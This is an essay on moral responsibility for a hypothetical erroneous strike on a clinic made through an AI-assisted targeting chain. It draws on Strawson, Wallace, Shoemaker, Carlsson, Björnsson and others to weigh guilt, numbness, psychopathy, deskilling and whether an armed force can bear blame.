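In *Strawson, Moral Responsibility, and the "Order of Explanation"* (2016), Patrick Todd argues against the view that our practices determine who is responsible. On that view, people with severe mental illness would become responsible if we started to hold them responsible, which is absurd. Todd compares the problem with humour. It is hard to believe that nothing anyone has ever laughed at was funny, which suggests that our laughter somehow determines what is funny, yet genocide wouldn't become funny if people laughed at it. The force that stops blaming its commanders raises the same problem in reverse, since failing to blame people shouldn't make them innocent.

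De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, answer Todd by separating two theses. The obtainment thesis says that we make someone responsible by holding them responsible or being disposed to do so. De Mesel and Heyndels reject it because it leaves no room for mistakes. They defend the criterion thesis, which says that our practices determine what counts for and against a person's being responsible, but whether a given person meets those criteria depends on how the world is. Similarly, if everyone began to call chairs "tables", the word "table" would gradually change its meaning, but chairs wouldn't turn into tables.

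According to the criterion thesis, our practice of blaming determines that ignorance excuses unless it comes from not bothering to look. In the clinic case, whether the commander opened the list is a fact about the world, which the computer logs may record. If the force stops blaming anyone, its officers may come to use "responsible" in a new sense, in which nobody was responsible for the clinic. The father is using the word in the old sense, so telling him that nobody was responsible in the new sense wouldn't answer his question.

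This is a good reply to Todd, but it raises another difficulty when the people blaming and the people blamed belong to different societies. Strawson accepts that reactive attitudes vary between times and cultures. If practices settle the criteria, somebody has to say whose practice counts: the force's, that of the people it bombs, or that of humanity in general. The least suspect criteria are those the force applies when its own members are the victims. If it would blame an allied officer for bombing its field hospital from an unread target list, it already has a criterion that applies to its own commander.

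R. Jay Wallace's account falls between the two orders of explanation. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), he starts, like Strawson, from the practice of blaming, and explains blameworthiness in terms of when it is appropriate to blame someone. But he thinks blame is appropriate only if it is fair, which depends on facts about the person. They must have violated a demand that others could justifiably make, and must have had the general ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. Wallace also allows that one can blame without feeling anything, provided one believes that resentment or indignation would be appropriate, so a calm investigator can blame a commander who was also calm.

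Gary Watson develops Strawson's idea in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), where he treats blame as a form of moral address. To resent someone is, at least implicitly, to make a demand of them, which makes sense only if they can understand it. The commander can understand the father's demand, even without ever being moved by it. If the force keeps its staff anonymous, the father doesn't know whom to address his demand to, which wrongs him further but doesn't make the commander any less responsible.

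Shoemaker's later theory, from 2017, is explicitly response-dependent. Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, explain that it covers only blameworthiness and one emotional response, a kind of anger at what an agent has done. A simple version would define the blameworthy as whatever people are disposed to be angry about. This definition works poorly for a long decision chain, because people tend to be angry with those they can see. Many would be angrier with the crew that fired than with the officer who allowed 60 seconds for each check, even if the crew had no reason to doubt the coordinates.

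Shoemaker therefore says that the blameworthy is whatever merits anger. Anger is fitting only if there is the right sort of reason for it. If someone paid you to be angry with the crew, you would have a reason for anger, but it would have nothing to do with whether the crew had done wrong. De Mesel and Heyndels find the theory unstable because it isn't clear how its description of human anger connects with its standard for when anger is fitting. An investigator meets this problem as soon as two people disagree about whether anger at the lawyer is fitting. They can settle the disagreement only by looking at what the lawyer knew, what else he or she could have done and how much he or she cared, which Wallace would also have them examine.

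### Deserving to feel guilty

The theories discussed so far focus mainly on other people's feelings. A newer group centres on the wrongdoer's own guilt. None of these newer theories requires the wrongdoer to feel anything, although they may seem the most likely to support the no-responsibility claim.

In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson begins with the view, which he attributes to Pamela Hieronymi and Peter Graham, that resentment is a judgement that can be correct or incorrect. In Graham's example, Adam passes a window and sees Sam being tortured. Sam knows that Adam can't help him, but as Sam's agony grows, Adam involuntarily smiles with delight. Graham thinks Sam's resentment is entirely appropriate because the smile shows a lack of respect. He doesn't count resentment as a sanction, so he doesn't think it unfair to resent people for what they couldn't control.

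Carlsson objects that we want to know who is blameworthy partly in order to know whom we may reproach. Reproach can hurt, and the mere fact that a judgement is correct doesn't license anyone to hurt the person it concerns. Yet other people's blame is also a poor place to look for deserved harm, because they may keep it to themselves, or the wrongdoer may not care. Guilt is different, since a feeling that didn't hurt wouldn't be guilt. Carlsson builds his account on this:

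1. To be blameworthy for something is to deserve to feel guilty about it.
2. To feel guilty is to suffer.
3. A person deserves to suffer for something only if it was under their direct or indirect control.
4. A person is therefore blameworthy only for what was under their direct or indirect control.

Most of his paper defends the first premise. He thinks the second needs no defence, and he supports the third only by its intuitive appeal. "Indirect" control matters a great deal in the clinic case. Carlsson's example is a drunk driver who can't control the car but could have controlled the drinking. A commander who couldn't have known about the clinic on the day, but had turned down a briefing on the tool's error rate a month earlier, is in much the same position.

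Randolph Clarke thinks blameworthy people deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy, while Carlsson thinks deserving to feel guilty is what makes them blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility as Guiltworthiness* (Duggan 2018) defends a view close to Carlsson's, on which a person is responsible for a transgression, in the sense that opens them to blame, if and only if they deserve to feel moral guilt for it. Which view is right makes little difference to an investigation, because on either view investigators have to find out what the commander did, knew and controlled before they can tell whether the commander deserves to feel guilty.

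Whether the theory requires deserved guilt or actual guilt matters a great deal, however. Two commanders might approve identical lists unread, with the same information and the same power to refuse. Afterward, one lies awake for months, while the other sleeps well and forgets the clinic by the weekend. If responsibility required actual guilt, the first would be responsible for 14 deaths and the second for none, although they differ only in that the second cares less. The first commander could also escape responsibility by recovering from the guilt or taking a drug that dulled it. A force could protect its entire staff from blame by choosing software that kept them from feeling anything.

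If responsibility depends on deserved guilt, the two commanders are equally responsible, and the one who sleeps well lacks the guilt that both ought to feel. Under Carlsson's theory, callous people may never suffer as they deserve to, but the theory does explain why their calm counts against them.

The best objection to the guilt-based account is that some blameworthy people don't deserve to suffer at all. Björnsson (2022), in *Blame, deserved guilt, and harms to standing*, approaches it through non-moral self-blame. He imagines forming a false belief without checking the source because it suited a hypothesis he liked. When he discovers the mistake, he is briefly alarmed and annoyed with himself, resolves to check next time and moves on. Judy, a juggler, misjudges a throw in a routine with a chainsaw and two torches, blames herself and tries again. Both have fallen short of standards they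 rightly hold themselves to, and both are to blame. But their brief annoyance isn't really suffering, and neither deserves to suffer. If Björnsson could meditate the feeling away and still learn from the mistake, there would be nothing wrong with doing so.

Carlsson could reply that his account concerns only moral blame. Björnsson expects this, and argues that even moral blameworthiness doesn't require deserving to suffer. He accepts that people who have done serious wrong typically deserve the pain of recognising it, but explains this by the poor quality of will that moral blame targets.

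Björnsson's meditation test gives different results for different people in the chain. Suppose the lawyer was slightly at fault for not insisting on separate reviews near housing. On hearing about the clinic, the lawyer sees the mistake at once, changes the rule that afternoon and writes a frank account for the families, all without anguish. The lawyer was still to blame, and it is hard to see what anguish would add. But if the commander who approved the list unread learned the lesson and then meditated the guilt away in an afternoon, the father could reasonably object that 14 deaths should weigh on a person for longer. Björnsson's objection therefore succeeds against defining blameworthiness as deserved guilt, but it remains plausible that people who are gravely at fault deserve to feel guilty. The objection doesn't help the no-responsibility claim, because Björnsson doesn't make blame depend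 on what the wrongdoer feels.

### Actual, possible and fitting feelings

These theories differ over whose feeling matters and what has to be true of it. A theory may require that someone actually has the feeling. It may instead require that the person is capable of the feeling and would have it in the right circumstances, or that the feeling is fitting, whether or not anyone ever has it.

To see which theories would make responsibility disappear, suppose nobody feels anything about the strike on the clinic. The dead can't resent it. Their families believe a gas main exploded, the force keeps the file secret, and the people in the chain feel no guilt. The table shows what would then happen to the commander's responsibility.

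| Whose feeling | It must be actual | It must be possible | It need only be fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (resentment) | Vanishes. No author here holds this. | Remains if the families would resent the strike once they knew the facts. Strawson, as Watson reads him. | Remains. Shoemaker, Wallace, Graham, Hieronymi. |
| Onlooker (indignation) | Vanishes. No author here holds this. | Remains if strangers would be indignant once they knew the facts. Strawson, as Watson reads him. | Remains. Shoemaker, Wallace, Graham, Hieronymi. |
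| Wrongdoer (guilt) | Vanishes. No author here holds this. | Remains if the commander is capable of guilt. Strawson, on exemptions. | Remains. Carlsson, Duggan. |

The no-responsibility claim depends on the view in the first column, which nobody discussed here defends. The obtainment thesis comes closest, but under it people's dispositions matter as well as what they actually do. The first-column view also has an ugly consequence for killing. If responsibility depended on the victims' actual resentment, nobody would be responsible for a strike that left no survivors and no mourners.

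Some of these classifications are rough. Watson takes Strawson to mean that regarding a person as responsible is being prone to react to them with these feelings, which isn't quite a theory of when the person actually is responsible. Carlsson and Duggan write about deserved guilt, which is stronger than fitting guilt because it means the person's suffering would be just. Wallace's test is fairness, which is also a moral standard and not just a matter of whether an emotion is correct.

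Strawson's exemption covers people who have no moral sense at all, and nobody loses their moral sense by sitting down at a screen. A commander who feels nothing in front of a list of 20 sites may weep at a soldier's funeral the same evening. A defender of the no-responsibility claim might appeal to the middle column and argue that screens and lists make people unable to feel guilt, but the lack of feeling in such cases comes from the situation, not from an incapacity in the person.

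### Tigard's denial of the gap

Some philosophers use Strawson's ideas to reach the opposite conclusion, that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with those who want to halt the use of AI because of the gap and with those who hope to bridge it. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's main argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human, we can hold that human responsible, so there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is, so the demand to hold someone responsible is a mistake and again there is no gap.

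Tigard also holds that responsibility is a "dynamic and flexible process" that can adapt to new technology, so that some kinds of responsibility might even apply to machines. Oimann and Tollon trace this to Strawson and to later writers who distinguish several kinds of responsibility. If the father can't fairly demand that the analyst suffer, he may still demand an explanation. Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Oimann and Tollon also class as response-dependent, centers his account on the person affected by the action. Tigard (2021) reports in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* that Coeckelbergh thinks an agent must be able to explain to those affected why it acted as it did, and that only humans can give such reasons.

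The second half of Tigard's argument is too quick. Suppose a hospital must have a named doctor in charge of every ward, and a patient dies on a ward that has none, though nobody on the ward did anything wrong. The family would be wrong to blame any of the nurses, but they could rightly complain that someone should have been in charge. Sparrow's demand that someone be able to answer for deaths in war is of the same kind. It applies to how the force fights, and it still holds when nobody can answer for a death.

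Tigard could answer that somebody failed to appoint the doctor, and that this person is responsible. Often this will be true. In the clinic chain, the officer who set the pace is the obvious candidate, and the argument gives us good reason to look for such people before announcing a gap. But it can't guarantee that we will always find one. Tigard concedes in the 2021 paper that very often no one deserves punishment or similar responses for harms that technology causes. He suggests that someone may then have good reason to take responsibility even though they are free of blame. This closes part of the gap, since the family gets someone who will answer, but it leaves open the part that concerns blame.

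Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by whether they believe in a responsibility gap and whether they explain responsibility through people's responses. Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree about the gap, but both rely on facts about control. Tigard and Coeckelbergh deny the gap on response-dependent grounds. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held a response-dependent theory and also believed in a gap.

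*Find the Gap* comes close to that combination. It starts from Strawson's idea that reactive attitudes drive our practices of responsibility, and adds that these practices help make people responsible agents. Even if I couldn't have foreseen the harm I did, my victim's indignation can move me to make sure it doesn't happen again. Autonomous systems break this exchange because they neither feel moral emotions nor respond to ours. The paper finds the same problem when it counts the people around the machine as part of the system.

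This worry applies to the clinic even though people approved the strike. The analyst had an excellent excuse but might still respond to the father's anger by insisting on a map of medical sites before the next shift. That can happen only if someone tells the analyst what was in the building.

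## Judging people who took part and felt nothing

People can't feel guilty about hitting a clinic if they don't know it was hit, so an assessor who finds that no one involved feels guilty should first ask who knows what the missiles hit. Suppose the force now tells them all and gives them the names of the 14 dead. A crew member, the commander, the analyst and the lawyer still say they feel no guilt, but for different reasons.

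### Four reasons for feeling no guilt

The crew member did nothing wrong. Headquarters described the site as a weapons store, and from the air it looked like the buildings around it. The assessor should find out what the crew could see before firing, and whether anyone would have answered a query in time. If the crew had no way of knowing what the site was, neither blame nor guilt is fitting. People who feel guilty see themselves as having done wrong, and the crew member hasn't.

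A commander who knew the system's error rate, approved the target list unread and doesn't care about the result deserves blame, and the lack of guilt is no defence. But the assessor has to judge the approval by what the commander cared about on the day. A shrug at an interview months later is weak evidence of that, since people often harden when accused. What the commander did after earlier reports of mistaken strikes is better evidence.

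The analyst couldn't sleep after the first wrong strike, eleven months ago, but now feels nothing about wrong strikes. The assessor should ask when the numbness began, whether it changed how the analyst did checks, and whether the analyst or a supervisor noticed. Some blame may be fitting, but how much depends on what caused the numbness and what effects it had.

The lawyer didn't realise that the decision was theirs. When they cleared weapons stores as a category, they thought they were giving general advice and that a colleague would review each building before it was bombed. There was no such colleague, so the lawyer's clearance was the only legal judgement anyone made about the clinic. The assessor should ask what the lawyer's orders said about later reviews, and whether one phone call would have corrected the mistake. If the force had promised a second review, blame isn't fitting. A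 lawyer who suspected that nobody did one, and didn't ask because the answer might mean more work, is much closer to the commander's case.

This kind of misunderstanding can affect several people at once. The analyst may think the commander decides, while the commander thinks the analyst already has. Both can then say sincerely that they never decided to kill anyone, although the strike could not have happened without them both.

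### Whether being unable to care is an excuse

The commander might say more boldly, "I can't care about these people, because I can't care about anyone." Strawson would tend to exempt such a person. Philosophers have tested this exemption mainly on psychopathy, a condition marked by a profound lack of empathy, remorse and guilt. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong says that less than one percent of people are psychopaths and that psychopathy comes in degrees.

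*Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) sets out Watson's middle position. Psychopaths can reflect on what they do, and some enjoy causing pain, so Watson thinks their cruelty is attributable to them. But he doesn't think they are accountable for it, because they can't take part in the moral exchange that he thinks blame requires.

Dana Nelkin exempts them more fully. She thinks people who can't see anyone else's interests as a reason may fail to show respect but can't show disrespect, so they aren't really cruel. She borrows Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can judge only whether things are tasty and how to get them. If Psychlops ate you, it would be ferocious but not malicious. Watson thinks psychopaths are different because they live among us as colleagues and relatives and can set themselves against us. Nelkin isn't convinced this gives them any more ill will than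 Psychlops has.

Talbert, T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith hold that psychopaths are open to blame. Talbert imagines two people who knowingly injure you to get what they want, without stopping to think about whether this is justified. One of them could have recognised that your interests counted, and the other is a psychopath who couldn't have. They foresaw the same injury and acted for the same reasons, so Talbert thinks you may resent both. This is persuasive about a victim's resentment but less so about reproach. When we reproach wrongdoers, we call on them to recognise what they did, and it is hard to see how we can fairly ask that of someone who can't.

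Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, gives a different argument for reducing the blame. Levy argues that how strongly we react to an act should depend on its moral content, which comes from the agent's intention and the facts the agent is aware of and treats as potentially relevant. An act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when the agent knows of them but disregards them, and least when the agent doesn't recognize them at all. Levy thinks psychopaths may know which acts are against the rules, much as an anthropologist knows the taboos of a foreign village, without seeing the rules as binding on themselves. The harm they do therefore has little moral content, and they deserve much less blame.

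To support this, Levy describes a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by not helping to hunt down an escaped slave. We would excuse this person, who ignored no real moral reason. Breaking a genuine moral rule feels the same to a psychopath, so Levy concludes that we should excuse that too. The example doesn't support much, because refusing to hunt an escaped slave isn't wrong and needs no excuse. But when a psychopath hurts someone, the psychopath can see the victim's pain and decides to discount it.

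Levy's second argument is that some psychopaths are bad at reliving their past and imagining their future. Levy infers that they don't fully understand what it is to have a life with plans in it, which is what a killer takes from a victim. One psychopath said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. But Levy adds that higher-functioning psychopaths seem able to carry out long-term plans, so this excuse may not cover them. It would also be hard to apply to an officer who had spent 20 years working towards a command.

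Researchers also disagree about what psychopaths understand. Children as young as three can tell acts that are wrong only because a teacher forbids them from acts, such as hitting, that would be wrong anyway. James Blair found that a small sample of imprisoned psychopaths couldn't reliably do this. Eyal Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl then asked prisoners to sort a list of acts, telling them in advance that half were wrong whatever the rules were, and psychopathy no longer predicted worse sorting. Levy objects that this version asked what most people would say, which one can know without agreeing. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether words for serious wrongs, such as "murder", set off a negative reaction in under a second. Prisoners low in psychopathy had this reaction, while those high in psychopathy showed little or none of it, though they reacted normally to unpleasant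 things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. He would not hold them accountable, but he would keep dangerous ones in secure treatment.

The case for an exemption is serious, but it covers very few people. It requires evidence that a person can't treat anybody's suffering as a reason, and indifference to the people in this clinic isn't enough. If the evidence did support the commander's plea, the assessor should ask whoever gave the commander power over life and death what they knew.

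### When the work makes people numb

The analyst's numbness is a different condition, since the analyst cared eleven months ago and may still care about other things. Even Levy's argument does little to excuse the analyst. Levy treats people as knowing facts they would recall if prompted, and the analyst would say at once that people live in the buildings on the screen. By that standard, the analyst knows of the moral reasons and disregards them, which is still a reason for blame.

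Some people may be worse at moral judgement because of how their work is organised. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this moral deskilling. The idea comes from studies of factory work, where automated tools made machinists' skills redundant. Vallor follows Aristotle in thinking that people acquire virtues such as courage and compassion through repeated practice. Soldiers learn when force is justified by deciding whether to use it, seeing the results and being corrected by more experienced people. If machines make these decisions, soldiers lose that practice, and without the skill even someone who sincerely wants to act well won't manage to.

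Vallor doesn't think a human veto is enough. A person supervising many machines, with a fraction of a second for each veto, has no time to investigate or reflect. To be fit to overrule a decision, a person must also have made many decisions of the same kind, and she asks where future supervisors would get that experience. One of her examples is software developed at West Point that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to choose mid-level lieutenants over top commanders. If officers came to rely on such rankings, she wonders whether their work would still require any moral skill. The clinic's analyst is in a similar position, having checked thousands of nominations without ever choosing a target.

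An assessor should distinguish deskilling from numbness, since either can occur without the other. An analyst may feel nothing and still know what a doubtful target looks like, or may be desperate to avoid killing civilians but not know what to look for.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that soldiers learn moral judgement mainly from war. Few see enough combat to form habits there, and if judgement did come mainly from war, civilians who had never fought would be in no position to oversee an army. Hovd discusses Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor admires. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, Thompson landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops. Hovd points out that he had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been active in his church and the Boy Scouts. Such a person could bring good judgement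 to a targeting desk on the first day. Hovd thinks new technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what the institution can do, because professional virtues depend partly on the roles and structures in which people exercise them. For example, if the software doesn't let an analyst request a second image, even a very conscientious analyst can't act on a doubt.

Vallor and Hovd agree that an organisation can make decent people worse at moral decisions, which supports shifting some of the blame to its leaders. The reasoning is the same as for Carlsson's drunk driver, except that here one person causes the impairment and another acts under it. The officer who set the pace is to blame for the analyst's numbness if the officer could have arranged the work differently and knew, or should have known, that it would dull people.

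The analyst's numbness contributed to the clinic strike only if it changed what the analyst did. Many surgeons feel nothing when they cut into a patient, and their patients may be safer for it. Suppose the logs show that the analyst caught seven of each day's ten errors in the first month but now catches five. Two of the five errors missed on the day of the strike are then due to the decline. If all five were equally hard to spot, there is a 40 percent chance that the analyst would have caught the clinic error in the first month. If the analyst had caught five a day from the start, the numbness would be a reason to look after the analyst but would not help explain the strike.

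An analyst who noticed in the fourth month that they had stopped looking at the neighbouring houses, but told nobody, still shares the blame with the officer. But numbness can keep people from noticing it in themselves, so it matters whether anyone else was watching for a drop in the number of sites the analyst removed.

### When a blameless person should feel the burden

The crew member has done nothing wrong, but it would still be disturbing if they heard about the clinic and felt nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel something different from what any bystander feels, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. We would be right to tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but we would also wonder about him if he agreed too readily. Alexander (2025), in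 *Conscientious Centaurs*, applies the example to people who use autonomous weapons. He quotes David Sussman, who thinks other people should excuse the driver but the driver should resist excusing himself.

In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf considers equally careless drivers, only one of whom happened to kill a child. She thinks they are equally blameworthy, but that something would be wrong with the driver who killed the child if he felt no worse than the others. She describes a virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their results, even beyond what others could strictly demand, and compares it to generosity. For example, someone who accidentally breaks a friend's vase should offer to replace it, even if the friend has no right to insist.

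Wolf compares taking responsibility for a blameless killing to generosity, which we can admire but can't order. If that comparison holds, the force shouldn't punish a crew member who doesn't take responsibility in this way. Crew members can show this virtue largely by what they do. They might ask to know what happened, answer the inquiry's questions fully and write to the families if the families want that. They can do all this without thinking of themselves as killers who deserve to suffer.

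Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that even justified harm leaves a moral remainder, which must stay with the humans who decide. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, imagines an algorithm that decides when to switch off a patient's life support. The algorithm might choose as well as the family would and spare them pain, but he feels they should bear the responsibility. He takes a similar view of autonomous weapons and writes, "Someone should bear the moral burden of war." He admits that fewer soldiers would suffer if machines bore it, which would be better by a simple count of suffering. But he thinks people who handed the burden over would become worse people.

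Scharre's sentence is about war as a whole and doesn't specify who the "someone" is. He calls it a tragedy that young soldiers carry guilt for killing when the whole nation is responsible. So one can agree with him and still hope that the crew member sleeps well, as long as the people who started the war, bought the tool and set the pace sleep less well.

The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that if autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of war as well as humans do on average, using them would put fewer young people in a position to kill, and so fewer would come away traumatised or culpable. The harm to soldiers includes moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. Its symptoms can include misplaced guilt, loss of trust and suicide. *A Taste of Armageddon*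 treats moral injury as a deterioration of character that just institutions are committed to preventing, and asks whether that commitment would oblige armies to replace soldiers with machines.

Drone crews offer the closest evidence on people who kill through a screen, but most of it concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which centres more on fear. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) reports a survey in which 4.3 percent of US Air Force drone operators described moderate to severe PTSD symptoms. The rate among troops returning from deployment was 10 to 18 percent. In military records, the rate for drone operators was below 1 percent, but records include only people who came forward, and the survey result depends on who chose to answer. Alexander cites a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber that found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots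 of manned aircraft, and a review that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews.

Researchers have better figures on moral injury for other groups than for drone crews. In *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (2025), Litz and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,002 veterans with a questionnaire designed to separate moral injury from milder distress. In two recent American surveys, one of combat veterans and the other of veterans, health workers and first responders, about 6 percent of each sample screened positive for moral injury. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the American defence act for fiscal 2026 orders a study of moral injury and other conditions among drone operators and the intelligence staff who support them.

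Even a good figure for drone crews might not apply to the clinic's chain. *The Distance Paradox* describes how crews of the Reaper drone see targets so closely that the targets can seem human again. Alexander quotes a former wing commander who said the target was 18 inches away, the distance to the screen, not 8,000 miles. But the clinic's commander saw one entry in a list of 20. That might protect the commander from moral injury, or it might only postpone the distress. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks that troops who fight from far away may not come to terms with what they did until long after their service.

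The risk of moral injury is a good reason not to make blameless people feel guilty, but it doesn't justify keeping them ignorant. A crew member who learns the truth from a newspaper ten years later has had no help and no chance to answer the families. The force can tell the crew what happened, say clearly that they were not at fault and make sure they aren't alone with the news. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2026) presented a model in which social support directly reduces moral injury among drone crews and also weakens the effect of watching combat from a distance.

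### A platoon leader who said it was his decision

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a firefight, he recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026), when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call, his stomach dropping, and immediately telling his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

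Ramos had the same kind of excuse as the clinic's commander, because other people had supplied the information and all of it agreed. His was better, since he had weighed the reports under fire, while the commander hadn't read the list. Whether Ramos was at fault depends on what else a careful platoon leader could have checked. But he took responsibility before anyone had worked that out, as Wolf's virtue would lead a person to do.

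It was also easier for Ramos to see that the decision was his. He had given the order to people he knew, he learned within moments that it was wrong, and he had a particular officer to tell. In the clinic's chain, the analyst may never hear what happened to a site after passing it, and the commander approved 195 sites that day. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants humans to make the final decision.

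A statement like Ramos's is useful to an assessor even if the speaker feels nothing, because it identifies someone who will answer questions. But it can also end an inquiry too early. If the clinic's commander says, "It was my decision," the superiors may be relieved to stop there, and nobody will ask who allowed 60 seconds for each check. The assessor should accept the commander's statement and still interview the officer who set that limit.

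## Judging armed forces and machines

The officer who set the 60-second limit may also have a good answer. Suppose the limit came from a manual written years ago for a tool that nominated 20 sites a day. The manual's writers have retired, and nobody's job includes revising it. Suppose also that the commander read every list and that everyone else did what a competent person in their post would do. The investigator then has no individual left to blame, yet the strike on the clinic still looks like somebody's fault. The remaining candidates for blame are the armed force as a whole and the software.

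### Whether an army can be an agent

Some philosophers think a well-organised group can be responsible in its own right. Peter French, who called the corporation a moral person in a 1979 article, looks for commitments that an organisation has adopted through its formal procedures. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, defend a similar view and count branches of the military among the groups that qualify. An army has positions on what is true, goals, and plans for reaching them. Its members act on these at work whether or not they agree with them, so a soldier who thinks a campaign is pointless still loads the aircraft. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the army's positions and goals function as beliefs and desires, and that they belong to the army because they can't be inferred from its members' opinions.

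Christian List and Philip Pettit support this view with a puzzle about voting, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose a force may attack a site only if there are weapons in it, the expected civilian harm isn't excessive, and there is no safer way to attack. Three officers consider the clinic:

| | Weapons inside? | Harm acceptable? | No safer way? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
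| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The officers unanimously reject the attack if they vote on it directly, but the force attacks if they vote on the three conditions and let the results decide. Voting directly on the attack leaves the force with a decision that contradicts its own stated reasons. Shoemaker (2019) explains in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* that Pettit thinks most organisations are under great pressure to vote on the reasons instead, because they have to stay consistent with their mission and past decisions. A group that votes this way will sometimes do what none of its members thinks it should.

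Each officer can then point to their own votes as a sign that they aren't responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) finds this defence in all cases of this kind. It is weak here because all three officers thought the attack was wrong but let the voting rule settle it, when any of them could have objected. The puzzle is better evidence that a force can reach a judgement its members don't share than that the members are innocent.

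Björnsson and Hess describe another way an organisation's decisions can differ from what its members want, and it is closer to the clinic case. Junior staff draft the options for a company's board, which never sees the ones they drop. A board of environmentalists can therefore approve a plan that damages the environment. In the clinic case, the commander could approve a site or remove it. If the screen never gave the option of watching the building for another day, the decision reflected how the force prepares its lists as well as what the commander wanted.

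### Guilt without the feeling

Even if an army can act, it may be the wrong kind of thing to blame. Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School argues that we can blame only those who experience guilt, that guilt requires feelings, and that corporations have none. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she doesn't mean this to excuse corporate wrongdoing. Michael McKenna, drawing on Strawson, compares holding people responsible to a conversation in which resentment calls for an emotional reply, and he is extremely sceptical that a corporation can take part in one.

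Björnsson and Hess answer by looking at what guilt does. People who feel guilty believe they are to blame and keep their attention on what they did. They express regret, put up with harsh treatment, compensate the victim and change their ways. They do this because they were at fault, not mainly to look better. Björnsson and Hess think an organisation that can be in a state that plays the same role has what moral agency requires, even if it feels no pain.

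Their example is Acme, an invented chemicals firm whose new production line appears to have polluted a river. The board investigates and votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find the causes, gives money to environmental groups and starts the clean-up. All this could happen even if the employees privately thought the accusation was false. As LeBar (2019) observes, the argument has to show that the organisation itself, and not just its members, has the relevant properties.

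For the force that bombed the clinic, the equivalent of guilt would begin with adopting an official finding that it killed 14 civilians and that its own procedures were at fault. "A strike resulted in casualties" would not be enough, because a force can say that about a strike it still thinks was right. The force would also need to keep the case from being forgotten, for example by making every new commander read the file before approving a list.

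Changed procedure is a harder test because the force has to give something up. If it raises the checking time from one minute to two, it cuts wrong strikes from about five a day to about two, but each analyst checks half as many sites. Björnsson and Hess think such disruption can play the role that pain plays in guilt, since an organisation is motivated to avoid it. Repair would include treating the wounded, rebuilding the clinic, compensating the families and answering their questions.

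A force might do all this only because a journalist had found the clinic. An investigator can test this by checking how the force handled the other four sites it wrongly hit that day, assuming nobody outside knows about them. If the force also investigated those strikes and compensated the people it harmed, it was acting from a standing commitment and not just from worry about its reputation.

Shoemaker grants that an organisation could have an equivalent of guilt, but denies that it could have an equivalent of remorse. People are more likely to forgive someone who apologises, compensates them or resolves to change, but in psychologists' studies sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness. Remorse, on his account, is pain at what one did, felt from the victim's perspective. If we learn that someone apologised without remorse, we lose our reason to forgive them. When we blame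 someone angrily, we demand that they acknowledge what they did in this way. A corporation can't do so, and therefore isn't a sensible target for the anger.

Other philosophers, including Pamela Hieronymi, Talbert and Smith, treat blame mainly as protest. An enslaved person can rightly blame a slaveholder who is only amused by the blame, because the point is to stand up for oneself. People who protest against an organisation are asking it to stop and act differently, which it can do. Shoemaker thinks blame involves more than protest, since people also protest without blaming anyone, as at a vigil outside a prison before an execution. He proposes that there is more than one kind of responsibility, so an organisation can be blameworthy even though it can't be a proper target of anger.

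This conclusion seems right, and an inquiry loses very little by accepting it. The father whose daughter died can demand that the force admit what it did, change its procedures and compensate him, and the force can do all three. If he wants someone to understand what it is like to lose her, he needs to meet a person. A general who visits him may feel real remorse, but that remorse belongs to the general and not to the force.

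### What remains for the members

When an army accepts blame for a killing, its members may still be to blame too. Björnsson and Hess point out that if one person hires another to do something, we often hold both responsible, and they see no reason to treat an organisation and its managers differently. So a commander who approved target lists without reading them can't excuse himself on the grounds that the army has already accepted the blame.

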